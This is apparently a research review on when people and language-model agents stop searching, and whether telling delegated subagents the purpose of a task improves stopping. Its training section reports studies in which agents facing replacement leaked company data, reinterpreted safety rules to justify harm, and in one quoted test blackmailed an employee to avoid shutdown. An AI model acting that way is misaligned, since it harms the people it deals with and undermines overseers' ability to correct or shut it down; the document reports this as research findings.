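The cap reduced the waste from about eight chocolates to about two, and the participants who had it were happier. It worked even though 12 was well above the number people wanted to eat. A manager who has only a rough idea of how much work is useful might therefore still prevent the worst excesses by setting a generous limit. A limit below the amount she needed would do harm, but nobody in this experiment faced that risk.

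These experiments suggest that knowing the reason for a task isn't always enough to prevent overwork. Participants knew what the chocolates were for and still earned too many. The experiments don't support the claim that people overwork because they lack the reason, since participants had it and nobody had delegated the work to them. Participants who had to name a number of jokes learned nothing new about what the jokes were for, yet they earned about 40 percent fewer. An agent given a good reason may likewise need to work out at the start how much the purpose requires.

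### Stopping when it feels like enough

When an instruction doesn't specify how much is enough, people have to judge for themselves, and they seem to rely partly on their mood. In a 1993 study, Leonard Martin and three colleagues told some participants to stop a task when they thought they had done enough, and others to stop when they no longer enjoyed it. People in a bad mood continued longer than people in a good mood under the "enough" rule, but the reverse was true under the enjoyment rule.

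Britton and Davey (2022), in *An experimental investigation of the effect of negative mood on the deployment*, explain the reversal by supposing that people use their mood as information when answering the question the rule makes them ask. Someone who asks "Have I reached my goal?" tends to conclude that she has if she feels cheerful, but that she hasn't, and should carry on, if she feels gloomy. If she asks whether she is still enjoying herself, the same moods lead to the opposite decisions.

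Psychologists became interested in this because it might explain compulsive checking, in which a person repeatedly goes back to see whether the door is locked. MacDonald and Davey, in *A mood-as-input account of perseverative checking* (2005), gave healthy volunteers a proofreading task designed to resemble it. They varied the volunteers' mood and told them either to do as much as they could or to continue for as long as they felt like it. Volunteers who were in a bad mood and had been told to do as much as they could persisted most. They made more checks, spent longer on them and rechecked individual items more often than those in a bad mood who could stop when they liked.

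Britton and Davey describe an earlier experiment in which people listed everything they would check for safety or security before going on holiday. Among those using the "as many as can" rule, people in a bad mood listed more things and took longer, though their homes were presumably no less secure than the others'.

Later work makes the explanation less certain. Britton and Davey played gloomy choral music to some of their 59 students in a dim room and cheerful ballet music to the others in a bright one. The gloomy group agreed more with statements such as "better keep checking", so a bad mood may make people adopt the demanding rule as well as make it harder to satisfy. But the questionnaire measured what the students said they were thinking, and the statistics fitted equally well with the urge to check coming before the rule. In a thesis on worry and checking, Meeten compared sadness,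 anxiety and anger. The combination of mood and rule affected worrying but made no difference to a checking task. Van den Hout, Kindt and colleagues also published experimental criticism of MacDonald and Davey's account in *Compulsive perseveration* (2007).

These experiments measured stopping directly, so they are more relevant to the thesis than the chocolate study. A manager might ask a worker to find "as many as you can" when looking for suppliers, but that instruction gives no way to tell when the work is done. If the results hold, the worker may search for an extra afternoon because rain and a late train have put him in a bad mood. Knowing that the manager needs just one new name would give him a better basis for deciding when to stop. This last point is an inference, because the experiments varied people's mood and the stopping rule but not what they knew about the purpose. The experiments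 also can't show whether anyone stopped too late, because the proofreading had no use outside the experiment by which to judge how much checking was worthwhile.

### When the rule becomes the point

Some people know the reason for a rule and still follow it when it no longer makes sense. In his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*, the sociologist Robert Merton described how this happens to officials and called it a displacement of goals. One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian-born pilot who flew the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. When Balchen applied for American citizenship, officials held that he hadn't lived in the United States for five continuous years because he had been in Antarctica, even though he had gone there as a member of an American expedition, on a ship flying the American flag.

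Merton explains that a large organisation needs its officials to behave predictably, so it trains them to follow the rules strictly and builds their careers around doing so. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake, not as means to an end. These habits make the organisation efficient most of the time, but they also make it inefficient when officials apply a rule to unforeseen cases where it defeats its purpose.

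This is mainly an account of motivation. An official whose promotion depends on never breaking a rule has little reason to make an exception for Balchen, even if he understands why the rule exists. One way to tell a lack of motivation from a lack of information is to ask whether an explanation would change what the person does. It would change little about what the official does, and Hsee's participants did not need one. Shattuck's company commanders are a more useful comparison for delegated work. They had every reason to do what their battalion commander wanted, but many still chose something else, sometimes because they understood the same words differently than he did.

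Merton's process can also turn a problem of motivation into one of information. If the official who remembers why the residence rule exists trains his successor using only the rule book, she may be willing to make an exception for Antarctica but, like Yudkowsky's swordsman, not know that she should.

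## When language-model agents stop, and what telling them more changes

An agent can also have all the information it needs to stop and still carry on. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked for this by giving seven language-model agents a search tool that sometimes stopped working. They wanted to know whether an agent that kept using the broken tool had failed to notice the problem or had noticed it and not acted.

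### A search tool that stops working

The agents answered questions that take two steps, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born. Each question came with ten paragraphs to search, two of which contained the necessary facts. An agent could take up to eight actions, including giving its answer. When the search tool failed, it returned a paragraph from a different question. Depending on the run, the tool failed throughout, recovered after one, two or three bad results, failed only from the third result on, or never failed. An agent that stopped at the first bad result would miss the questions on which the tool recovered, while one that never stopped would waste all eight actions when the tool failed throughout.

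After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy whether that result had been useful. The question couldn't affect the search because the agent never saw it. In these copies, the models called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100 percent of the time. Four of the five models checked for this also recognised a paragraph with a necessary fact as useful between 77 and 98 percent of the time when they first retrieved it, so those four weren't just calling everything useless.

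But they seldom stopped. With the tool failing throughout, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless on 284 questions. It went on to answer only one of these when left alone, but got 114 right when the software forced it to answer after the fifth such result. In one run, it recalled at the sixth step that someone called Barlow is in a band, but kept searching until it ran out of actions. It answered the same question correctly when it was forced to stop.

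Knowing how late an agent stops doesn't reveal why it stopped. If a tool fails from the start, the number of useless results rises with every step, so an agent that always answers at its sixth action looks as if it is responding to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared agents at the same step. Suppose an agent has seen five results. In one run it judged all five useless, and in another it judged the second useful and the last three useless. An agent that stops because useless results have piled up should be more likely to answer in the first run. The measure is the difference between two probabilities:

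$$P(\text{answers} \mid \text{all results useless}) - P(\text{answers} \mid \text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

The difference is zero for an agent that goes only by how many steps it has taken or has left. In a simulation, an agent that always answered at its sixth action scored 0, and one that stopped after five useless results in a row scored 0.38. A negative score means the agent is more likely to answer if it has found something useful, which may be sensible, so the researchers also estimated the effect of useless results separately. For the three smallest general-purpose models, each additional useless result lowered the chance of an answer by one or two percentage points, when it should have raised that chance.

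### What each piece of information did

It may have been reasonable for the agents to carry on, because their original instructions mentioned neither the eight-action limit nor that a missing answer would count as wrong. Zhang and colleagues added such information one piece at a time, including a budget, a price and a stopping rule, all of which the manager looking for suppliers could have used instead of her reason. The table gives scores on the measure above for the four models tested under most of the conditions.

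| What the agent got | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission and a budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission, a budget and a price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Permission and a stopping rule in words | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
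| A running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not tested |
| A stopping rule enforced by the software | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Telling the models they could answer from memory changed little for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It made Qwen3-8B stop earlier, often too early. When the tool was going to recover after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result on 55 percent of questions.

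The budget had a clear effect on the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They now usually gave an answer, but mostly at the last allowed action. On a dead tool, the typical answer came at the eighth action with a limit of eight and at the sixteenth with a limit of sixteen. When the limit doubled, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 5.8 tool calls to 12.0, while its success rate on the dead tool went from 20.3 to 18.3 percent. Qwen3-32B's typical answer moved only from the sixth action to the seventh.

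Each call took 0.05 points off the score and a correct answer earned 1 point, so another search was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. The small models still waited for the deadline, and only Qwen3-32B responded to the evidence, though only partly. The written rule told agents to stop searching and answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it to some extent, while the other two answered early whatever they had seen. In case the agents were losing count, the researchers also showed them the number of useless results so far and asked them to weigh up whether to continue. Even then, none of the three small models used the count to decide when to stop.

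Giving an agent information could still improve its results. With the price stated, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 66.3 percent correct across the six types of run, compared with 51.8 percent when left alone and 61.1 percent when the software enforced the rule. Some of its lead over the enforced runs may come from a fix for badly formatted answers that the earlier runs lacked. It answered nearly every question, but when it stopped didn't depend on how many useless results it had seen. A manager who cares only about the number of correct answers might be happy with stating the price, but she would be less happy if she were paying for the searches and the agents searched more whenever their budget increased.

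To enforce the rule, the software removed the option to search after five useless results in a row, so the agent could only answer. This guarantees a positive score in the table. Average success also rose for all seven agents, which the rule didn't guarantee, although the gain for Claude Sonnet 5 was small enough to be chance. Doubling the budget no longer changed the typical stopping point. The agents had made correct judgements but had not turned a series of them into a decision to stop, a step that a few lines of ordinary code could supply.

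### Larger models, and a question nobody asked

Most of these tests used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small for 2026. Larger models did somewhat better. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without prompting, and it answered 69 of 100 questions with a dead tool. But when left alone, it ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule would have made it answer. The researchers used newer models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6-sol, only to label data, so the results don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would behave.

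Letting a model reason at length before each action didn't solve the problem either, because Qwen3-32B became quicker to stop without becoming better at judging when. With its reasoning mode on, it answered 97 percent of questions on a dead tool, up from 11 percent. But when the tool was going to recover after two failures, the model answered 47 percent of questions before seeing a real result.

None of the prompts explained what the answers were for, but the scoring treated them like answers in a pub quiz, where a wrong answer is penalized no more than a missing one and a player with no idea should always guess. Claude Haiku 4.5's 284 forced answers consisted of 114 right answers and 170 failures. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a newspaper that printed them all would be worse off than if it had printed nothing. Forcing an answer is worthwhile only if a wrong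 one does less than about two thirds as much harm as a right one does good.

The agents may therefore have been right to be reluctant to guess, but that doesn't justify continuing to use a broken tool. The best response for the newspaper would have been to stop and report that the search had failed, but the scoring gave no credit for that. The experiment also can't show how a stated purpose would have changed the agents' behaviour. It tested several substitutes for a purpose, each more explicit than a purpose would be, and they had less effect than one might expect.

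### Rewards that make every search worthwhile

Search agents may over-search partly because of how developers train them. A common method rewards the agent only for a correct final answer. Since extra searches don't reduce the reward, the agent benefits from any search that makes a correct answer even slightly more likely.

In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent this way. By the fiftieth training step it had almost stopped answering from memory, even when it could have done so correctly. The share of its searches made after it already had enough evidence rose throughout training, to about 50 percent.

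A fixed penalty on searches made the agent cut back on necessary searches as well as unnecessary ones. Its accuracy fell below that of the agent with no penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. One difficulty is that the right number of searches kept changing as the agent learned. It could answer 12.7 percent of the questions without searching at step 100 and 24.3 percent at step 300.

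Tang and colleagues therefore set the penalty separately for each question. The agent tries the question several times with the search tool and several times without it:

- If it succeeds often enough without the tool, it pays for every search.
- If it succeeds only with the tool, it pays only for searches beyond the fewest that any successful attempt used.
- If the attempts don't settle the matter, it pays nothing.

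The penalty applies only to correct answers, so the agent can't gain by giving up on hard questions, and it starts only once accuracy has levelled off. A 7-billion-parameter agent trained this way answered 48.7 percent of questions correctly with 0.97 searches per question. The most accurate competing method reached 49.8 percent with 2.19 searches, or about 110 extra searches for each additional correct answer. One more correct answer doesn't justify that many searches in a pub quiz, but it may easily do so in a hospital. The people training the agent have to choose a single tradeoff between accuracy and searching before anyone asks it a question.

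Rewarding only the final answer may also cause agents to stop too soon, because it gives them little guidance about earlier decisions. Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, address both errors during training. Their software estimates how new and how helpful each search result is. It tells the agent to stop after several results of little value, or to search once more if the agent quits while results are still valuable and it isn't yet close to the right answer. These messages become rarer as training goes on, and the finished agent works without them. Training a 3-billion-parameter agent without the stop and continue messages lowered its average accuracy from 41.1 to 38.0 percent.

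### Stopping before the evidence is sufficient

Agents without this training tend to make the opposite error. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined 28,493 records of agents searching for answers. Another model labelled the evidence at each step as good if it was clear and sufficient to answer the question. The table gives the shares of two errors, in percent.

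| Agent | Answered without ever finding good evidence | Found good evidence but gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained for search | 63.1 | 3.0 |
| Untrained, with worked examples in its prompt | 51.1 | 2.4 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3 | 8.5 |

Training made premature answers much less common but nearly tripled the rarer error of carrying on too long. This fits what Tang and colleagues found, although the two teams measured different things. An agent that learns to search more will answer too soon less often and carry on too long more often. Premature answers were also less accurate. The trained agents were right 31.6 percent of the time when they had good evidence and 8.4 percent when they had poor evidence.

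To reduce both errors, an agent has to learn to recognize sufficient evidence, and examples of good stopping may not teach it to do that. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a patient enough questions to make a diagnosis. Before training, the model rarely chose to stop, whatever the patient had said. After ordinary training on examples, it had learned that conversations which end well tend to be long, so it became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, regardless of the content.

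The researchers then trained the model on pairs of conversations that were identical except for the last question and answer. That exchange made a correct diagnosis much more likely in one conversation, where the model should stop, but not in the other, where it should continue. The model couldn't use length to tell them apart. On new pairs, the untrained model chose correctly 56.7 percent of the time, slightly better than chance, and the model trained on pairs did so 84.9 percent of the time. Adding written explanations of each decision to the training lowered this to 66.3 percent, but it made the model's stopping steadier and, on a small test, made its internal representations easier to sort into "stop" and "continue".

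Like the others, this study fixed the purpose in advance. The model learned when there was enough information to name the disease. A nurse deciding whether to send the patient to hospital might know enough after two questions, because several of the possible diseases would all require hospital care.

Stronger models also stop too early if something looks like an answer. In one of the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE* (2026), an agent has to find out which supplier held a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document names the supplier, so the agent has to work it out from certificates and delivery records. GPT-5.4 averaged 81.7 percent correct on such tasks. Adding one short document that confidently named a wrong answer cut its accuracy to 15.7 percent and its average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5.

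The model was able to do the work, since it got 91 of 100 tasks right when given all the records at once, along with the false document. Telling it to verify what it found raised its score from 12 to 28 in a set of single runs, and more specific instructions, which distinguished summaries from underlying records, raised it to between 64 and 67. "Verify" is as vague as "search thoroughly". The researchers could specify what to check only because they already knew what kind of trap they had set. A manager could instead have said that she was about to sign a contract with the supplier, which would be a reason to go back to the delivery records, but nobody tested an instruction like that.

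Other jobs, like the recall, need a complete result. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on updating software manuals after a change to the program. In 30.1 percent of the 1,267 audited updates, the agent edited the first page that seemed relevant and left other affected pages out of date. In 36.0 percent, it described a feature without looking into how readers use it. Asking what readers would do with the manual would have given the agent a reason to look for the other pages.

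### Longer tasks

Tests with other recent models show both errors on longer tasks. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) covers 19,371 runs by eight configurations of frontier models, in which agents had to repair software but met an obstacle they couldn't remove. The agents kept working after they had collected enough evidence to know they were stuck. This wasted effort, and most of their undesirable requests came after that point. They did better when they had a tool for passing the problem to someone else or when separate software monitored them.

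On long office tasks, by contrast, agents often quit with most of their budget left. *SkillHorizon* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol stopped after completing 11 of 81 required pages and using 172 of its 1,715 allowed tool attempts. The software around the model made a large difference. On 50 finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted 38 unsuccessful final answers in the benchmark's own set-up and eight when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex.

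Sometimes an agent stops early because it lacks information about what to do next. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents handled cases on behalf of patients, and all 87 of Gemini 3.7 Flash's incomplete runs ended before it reached the action limit. Giving it a verified route through the case raised its rate of complete success from 29.8 to 91.5 percent, so it had lacked this information. Missing information was mostly not the problem for the agents with the broken search tool, because telling them more seldom made them act on judgments they had already made.

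General ability doesn't seem to make agents good at stopping. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports that 17 models acted correctly in 80.6 percent of the tasks that called for action, but held back in only 59.1 percent of those that didn't. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier agents to predict at each step how much of their budget they would still need, and found only a weak correlation, about 0.35, between an agent's strength and its awareness of its budget. Both studies cover few models. Training aimed at stopping can improve it. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), agents whose rewards depended on the stated budget learned to keep to it, even for amounts they hadn't met in training, while agents rewarded only for completing the task complied poorly.

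### Understanding a reason and acting on it

A rationale helps only if the agent works out from it how much is enough and then stops there. The experiments with the broken tool suggest that an agent can work out how much is enough and still keep going. For example, an agent might read that the manager only wants to know whether a second supplier exists, correctly write that one new name will do, find one, and then look for another.

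This is an inference, because none of these studies gave agents a purpose and then varied it. A purpose might also work better than a count of useless results, because an agent may stop more readily when it has found the one name it needs than when it has to accept that its search failed. But the small model in the diagnosis study rarely stopped even when it had everything it needed.

One response is to have the agent read the rationale before it starts and write down a stopping condition, such as "one new supplier, or ten calls without finding any", which the software would enforce. Hsee's participants did something similar when they named the number of jokes they wanted before earning them. But an enforced condition is only as good as the reasoning behind it. Zhang and colleagues chose five useless results as their limit because their tool recovered after at most three. When they let it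 recover only after five, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41.0 to 19.7 percent. The right limit also depends on what the search is for. In a recall, five useless results from one trade directory are a reason to try another directory, and software that made the agent submit its final list at that point would leave suppliers without a warning.

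## What subagents are told, and what adding the reason changes

Someone who sets a limit on a search has to know what the search is for. When agents delegate a search to other agents, its purpose has to get from the user to the agent that does the search, normally through a brief. Developers have published several briefs and advice on writing them, so anyone can check whether they include a place to state the purpose.

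Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans how to answer a user's question and starts several subagents that search at the same time. On Anthropic's internal test, this system did 90.2 percent better than a single agent. Such systems also use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and early versions wasted many of them. Agents started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist. When the engineers watched agents work step by step, they saw some continue after they had enough results.

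The lead agent's instructions were part of the problem, because at first they could be as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent then explored the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

Teaching slides from UT Austin turn this advice into a form with four fields. In their example, a subagent must find out why a schedule PDF is out of date. It should return the cause, the line of code responsible and one minimal fix, leave the build system alone, and stop after one testable cause or 12 minutes. These limits suit someone who needs the right schedule online before this afternoon's class. But if the file has gone out of date every week this term, there may be several causes, and the person would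 want the subagent to keep looking after finding one. The form has no field for saying which of these situations applies.

### A place for the reason

Anthropic's own list of what belongs in a brief comes closer. ArthurChiao (2025), in *Anthropic 是如何构建 Multi-Agent Research 系统的*, translates the post into Chinese and reproduces the English prompts that Anthropic released with it. In the lead agent's prompt, Anthropic asks for the following "as appropriate":

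- a specific objective, ideally only one
- the form of the output
- background on the user's question, and how the subagent should contribute to the research plan
- the key questions to answer
- where to start, and which sources to trust or avoid
- which tools to use
- the limits of the task, if it needs any

The background item could hold a rationale, but the sample brief that follows, again on the semiconductor shortage, has none. It runs to well over a hundred words, names three chip manufacturers and several government websites, and specifies a dense report with timelines and figures, but it doesn't mention who wants the report. The subagent would therefore do the same work for a carmaker deciding whether to stockpile six months' worth of chips as for a bank valuing a chip manufacturer. The carmaker could stop reading once it was clear that the shortage would last longer than six months,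 while the bank might need the planned output of every new factory.

According to a delegation template on skills.sh, where developers share instructions for agents, a brief should define "WHAT and WHY, not HOW". In Claude Code, the orchestrator can write the brief in any form. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users to specify the scope and the output they want, and recommends "Explore how payments work" over "explore everything". The narrower wording helps, but it leaves out the reason, so someone fixing one failed payment and someone replacing the whole payment system could both use it.

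When Claude Code sends a subagent to search a codebase, it also chooses a level of thoroughness: quick, medium or very thorough. An orchestrator that knows the purpose of the search can convey part of it through this setting. The subagent then knows roughly how hard to look, but not what it must find before it can stop.

Even in a complete brief, the lead agent can't pass on a purpose it doesn't know. In the 2025 prompt, Anthropic tells the lead agent to consider what the user probably cares about most, but also not to ask the user any questions. If the manager types only "list the firms that supply part P", the lead agent can at best pass on a guess about why the manager wants the list.

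### Rules about effort

Anthropic found that agents "struggle to judge appropriate effort for different tasks", so it wrote rules about effort into the lead agent's prompt.

| Task | Rule |
|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 agent, 3 to 10 tool calls |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 subagents, 10 to 15 calls each |
| Complex research | More than 10 subagents with separate responsibilities |

Anthropic's prompt for subagents contains further rules that are not entirely consistent. It gives "when is the tax deadline this year" as an example of a task that should take fewer than five calls, but later requires at least five for every task. It allows up to 15 calls for very difficult tasks, then advises against more than ten. The absolute limit is 20.

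Anthropic reports that its rules for the lead agent help prevent too much work on simple questions, which had been a common failure, but it doesn't say by how much. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested often failed to stop at the right time when they had a budget or a rule in their prompt, so the effect may vary between models.

A larger problem is that the rules tie effort to a question's complexity rather than to how much depends on the answer. Anthropic's examples of straightforward questions, suitable for one subagent, include listing all the Fortune 500 companies. The manager's request for a list of suppliers looks much the same. Ten calls would be more than enough if she needed one new name, but probably far too few if she were planning a recall.

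Anthropic also tells agents to decide when to stop based on what they find. A subagent should stop when it no longer finds new relevant information, and the lead agent should stop when more research brings diminishing returns and it can give a "good enough" answer. As before, this suits a search for a low price better than a search for a recall. In the prompt's example, a user wants the five fastest-growing startups, and the lead agent should stop once it has identified the likely five with high confidence. A journalist filling a sidebar would be satisfied sooner than an investor about to buy shares in all five.

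### The supplier search, two levels down

By default, Claude Code allows up to three layers of subagents below the main conversation. Suppose the manager has told the orchestrator that part P is catching fire and that she needs a list of its suppliers for a recall. The orchestrator divides the work by country and tells one subagent to find the firms in Germany that supply P and return each firm's name and address, with a link to the evidence. That subagent divides its work again and tells another to search a trade directory in Hamburg for P and return the same details.

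The last agent can infer from this that somebody probably means to contact the firms, since they want addresses. The directory is probably one of several sources, so the agent needn't look anywhere else. It can also tell when it has read the last page of results.

But suppose one entry belongs to a firm that stopped making P two years ago. A buyer has no use for this firm, whereas a recall team has to reach it because its parts may still be in use. The agent's brief doesn't settle the question, and several others are just as open:

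| What the last agent finds | If the manager wants to know whether a second supplier exists | If she wants a low price | If she is planning a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that makes P now | Report it and stop | Add it, and continue while another quote is worth the effort | Add it and continue |
| A firm that made P until two years ago | Leave it out | Leave it out | Add it |
| An entry that says only "pump parts" | Skip it if there are easier leads | Check it if that is quick | Check it |
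| The directory's website fails halfway | Stop if it has one name | Try another source | Try again, and report the gap |

The subagent in the middle can't help, because nobody told it about the recall either. Even if each agent passes on the reason four times out of five, the reason reaches the third layer only about half the time.

A word the orchestrator adds in good faith can do more damage than an omission. If it asks for "current suppliers", which sounds more precise, every agent below it will leave out the former manufacturers. Adding the six-word clause "because we have to recall it" would have answered most of the questions in the table.

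### Evidence from training

Training experiments suggest that a reason can give a model information that instructions and examples leave out. After a language model's initial training, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage between the two, in which the model reads documents about the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.

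In their simplest experiment, the examples expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, received the same examples. One copy had already read documents that attributed the preferences to valuing affordability, and the other had read documents that attributed them to favoring American things. The first copy then preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese preferences fit either value, much as "list the firms that supply part P" fits several purposes, and the stated reason determined how each model applied the examples to new cases.

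The researchers also tested agents that discovered they might be replaced and could prevent it by doing harm, such as by leaking company data. Two larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B, misbehaved in 68 and 54 percent of these tests on average. Training on both the documents and examples of good behaviour lowered the rates to 5 and 7 percent. A rival method, which used examples with the reasoning written out but no documents, lowered them to 48 and 14 percent.

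Li and colleagues found that adding either reasons or more detail to rules reduced misbehaviour. They compared three versions of the same five rules: the rules alone, the rules with reasons, and the rules with more detailed subrules that were about as long in total as the reasons. The difference between the two additions was clearest for what they call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. The table shows how often this happened, in percent.

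| What the model learned | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules with detailed subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules with reasons | 2 | 0 |

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 4. They trained it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to do something unethical in situations like those in the test. This lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training on conversations in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas achieved the same improvement with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

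Both studies come from Anthropic and its fellows programme, and they share several researchers. More importantly, they concern training and values, not how a brief affects when a subagent stops. The models in the first study were trained on 41 million tokens of documents, while a subagent reads a one-sentence reason in its brief once. So the results don't show that a subagent told about the recall would search for longer. A direct test would give many subagents the same search with different reasons, or with none, and compare when they stopped.

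### The case for leaving the reason out

An orchestrator uses subagents partly to keep each one's context short, and a reason makes it longer. In the 2025 prompt, Anthropic tells the lead agent to describe everything a subagent needs in the fewest words possible. But a reason adds little compared with the rest of a conversation. Giving twenty subagents a twenty-word reason adds 400 words in total, while giving each of them a conversation of 100,000 tokens adds two million tokens. Even so, Anthropic says that a fork, a subagent that starts with the whole conversation, costs less than a fresh one when the task needs the same background, because the software can reuse work it has already done on that text.

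Secrecy is a better objection to giving the reason. A subagent that knows about the recall may type "part P recall" into a search engine or mention it in an email to a supplier. The orchestrator can reveal less by turning the reason into instructions, such as "include former manufacturers, and treat a missing firm as a serious error", although an attentive reader might still guess the reason. Withholding it is also risky, because a subagent that doesn't know a plan is secret has no particular reason to be discreet. If the company is secretly planning to buy one of the firms, the orchestrator should at least tell the subagent not to contact any of them.

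A subagent may also treat the purpose as permission to do more than its task. Once it knows about the recall, it might start writing to the firms itself. Kutasov and colleagues quote an extreme case from one of their tests, in which an agent's goal was to serve American interests and the company was about to shut it down. The agent reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from serving that goal, so it decided to blackmail an employee over an affair. The scenario was fictional and the goal was far broader than the reason for a supplier list, but it shows how much an agent can justify with a purpose that has no limits attached.

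In the figures on policy misuse, however, models that had learned the reasons for their rules twisted those rules less often. Whether a reason leads an agent to overreach may therefore depend on how narrow the reason is. "For the recall team, who will contact the firms themselves" explains why the list has to be complete and makes clear that contacting the firms is the team's job. Developers can also enforce such limits. For example, Claude Code's built-in subagent for exploring code has no tools for editing files, so it can't fix what it finds.

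### When the added context is wrong

Orchestrators sometimes pass on false information. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, asked four models for lists of simple facts, such as the release years of five titles or the economic growth of four countries. In one set-up, a single agent searched the web for everything. In others, an orchestrator with no search tool could hand each item to a subagent running on the same model. Some facts dated from before the models' training data ended and some from after. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

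| Set-up | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no search | 53 | 1 |
| One agent with search | 77 | 75 |
| Orchestrator that has to delegate | 77 | 66 |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74 | 64 |

Delegation did little harm on older facts but lowered accuracy by about ten points on newer ones, partly because orchestrators added details that were not in the user's request, such as an author or whether a title was a book or a film. When GPT-5 had to delegate and named the medium of a book, it was right 93 percent of the time for older books and 6 percent of the time for newer ones.

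In one case, the title was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of the song "The Night We Met" by Lord Huron, and the subagent correctly answered 2015. In another, GPT-5 described the 2026 novel *The Calamity Club* as a film. The subagent saw the novel three times in its search results but guessed 1913 anyway, and GPT-5 accepted the guess.

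These false details were about the items, but an orchestrator could invent a reason in the same way. If it has only the manager's bare instruction, it may add "because the company wants a cheaper source", since that is the usual reason for such a list. This would be worse than adding nothing, because a subagent with the bare instruction might wonder how complete the list has to be, while one given the false reason will stop after a few good quotes without asking.

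An orchestrator can lower this risk by giving a reason only when it has one and labelling any guess as a guess. It could also include the user's own words in the brief. If the subagent looking for *The Calamity Club* had seen the original request, it could have noticed that the user had never mentioned a film.

### Asking for the reason

A subagent that lacks the reason might be able to ask for it. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work out when asking is worthwhile. In their main example, several agents each handle a purchase for the same manager without knowing one of the requirements, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. An agent can search old orders for the requirement, ask the manager, or continue with work that doesn't depend on it. The manager is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

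Let *p* be the probability that the old orders contain the requirement, and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. After *k* failed searches, the probability that the next one succeeds is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds 30 percent of the time. If it fails, the next has a 21 percent chance, and after five failures the chance is down to 2 percent. An agent that has already finished its other work and asked its question should keep searching while the manager is busy, as long as

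$$q(k)\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c$$

Here *c* is the cost of a search, η is the cost of the manager's time spent answering, *w* is the cost of each period of delay, and *a* is the probability that she is available in a given period. A successful search saves her time and the wait. If *w* and η are 1, *a* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1, the agent should stop searching after five failures.

When it should ask in the first place depends on the cost of interrupting her with a question. With the same figures, Wang and colleagues find these thresholds:

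| Cost of the interruption | Failed searches before asking |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or less | 0 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 60 | 6 |

An agent with other useful work to do can be better off asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the chance that the manager has to answer under the best policy rises from 50 to 75 percent when one unit of such work is added. They therefore warn against judging agents only by how rarely they ask. When several agents are waiting, which question the manager should answer first can depend on all the others. On simulated sets of three or four tasks, their policy, designed to account for this, had an average cost 18 to 31 percent lower than three standard rules for when to ask.

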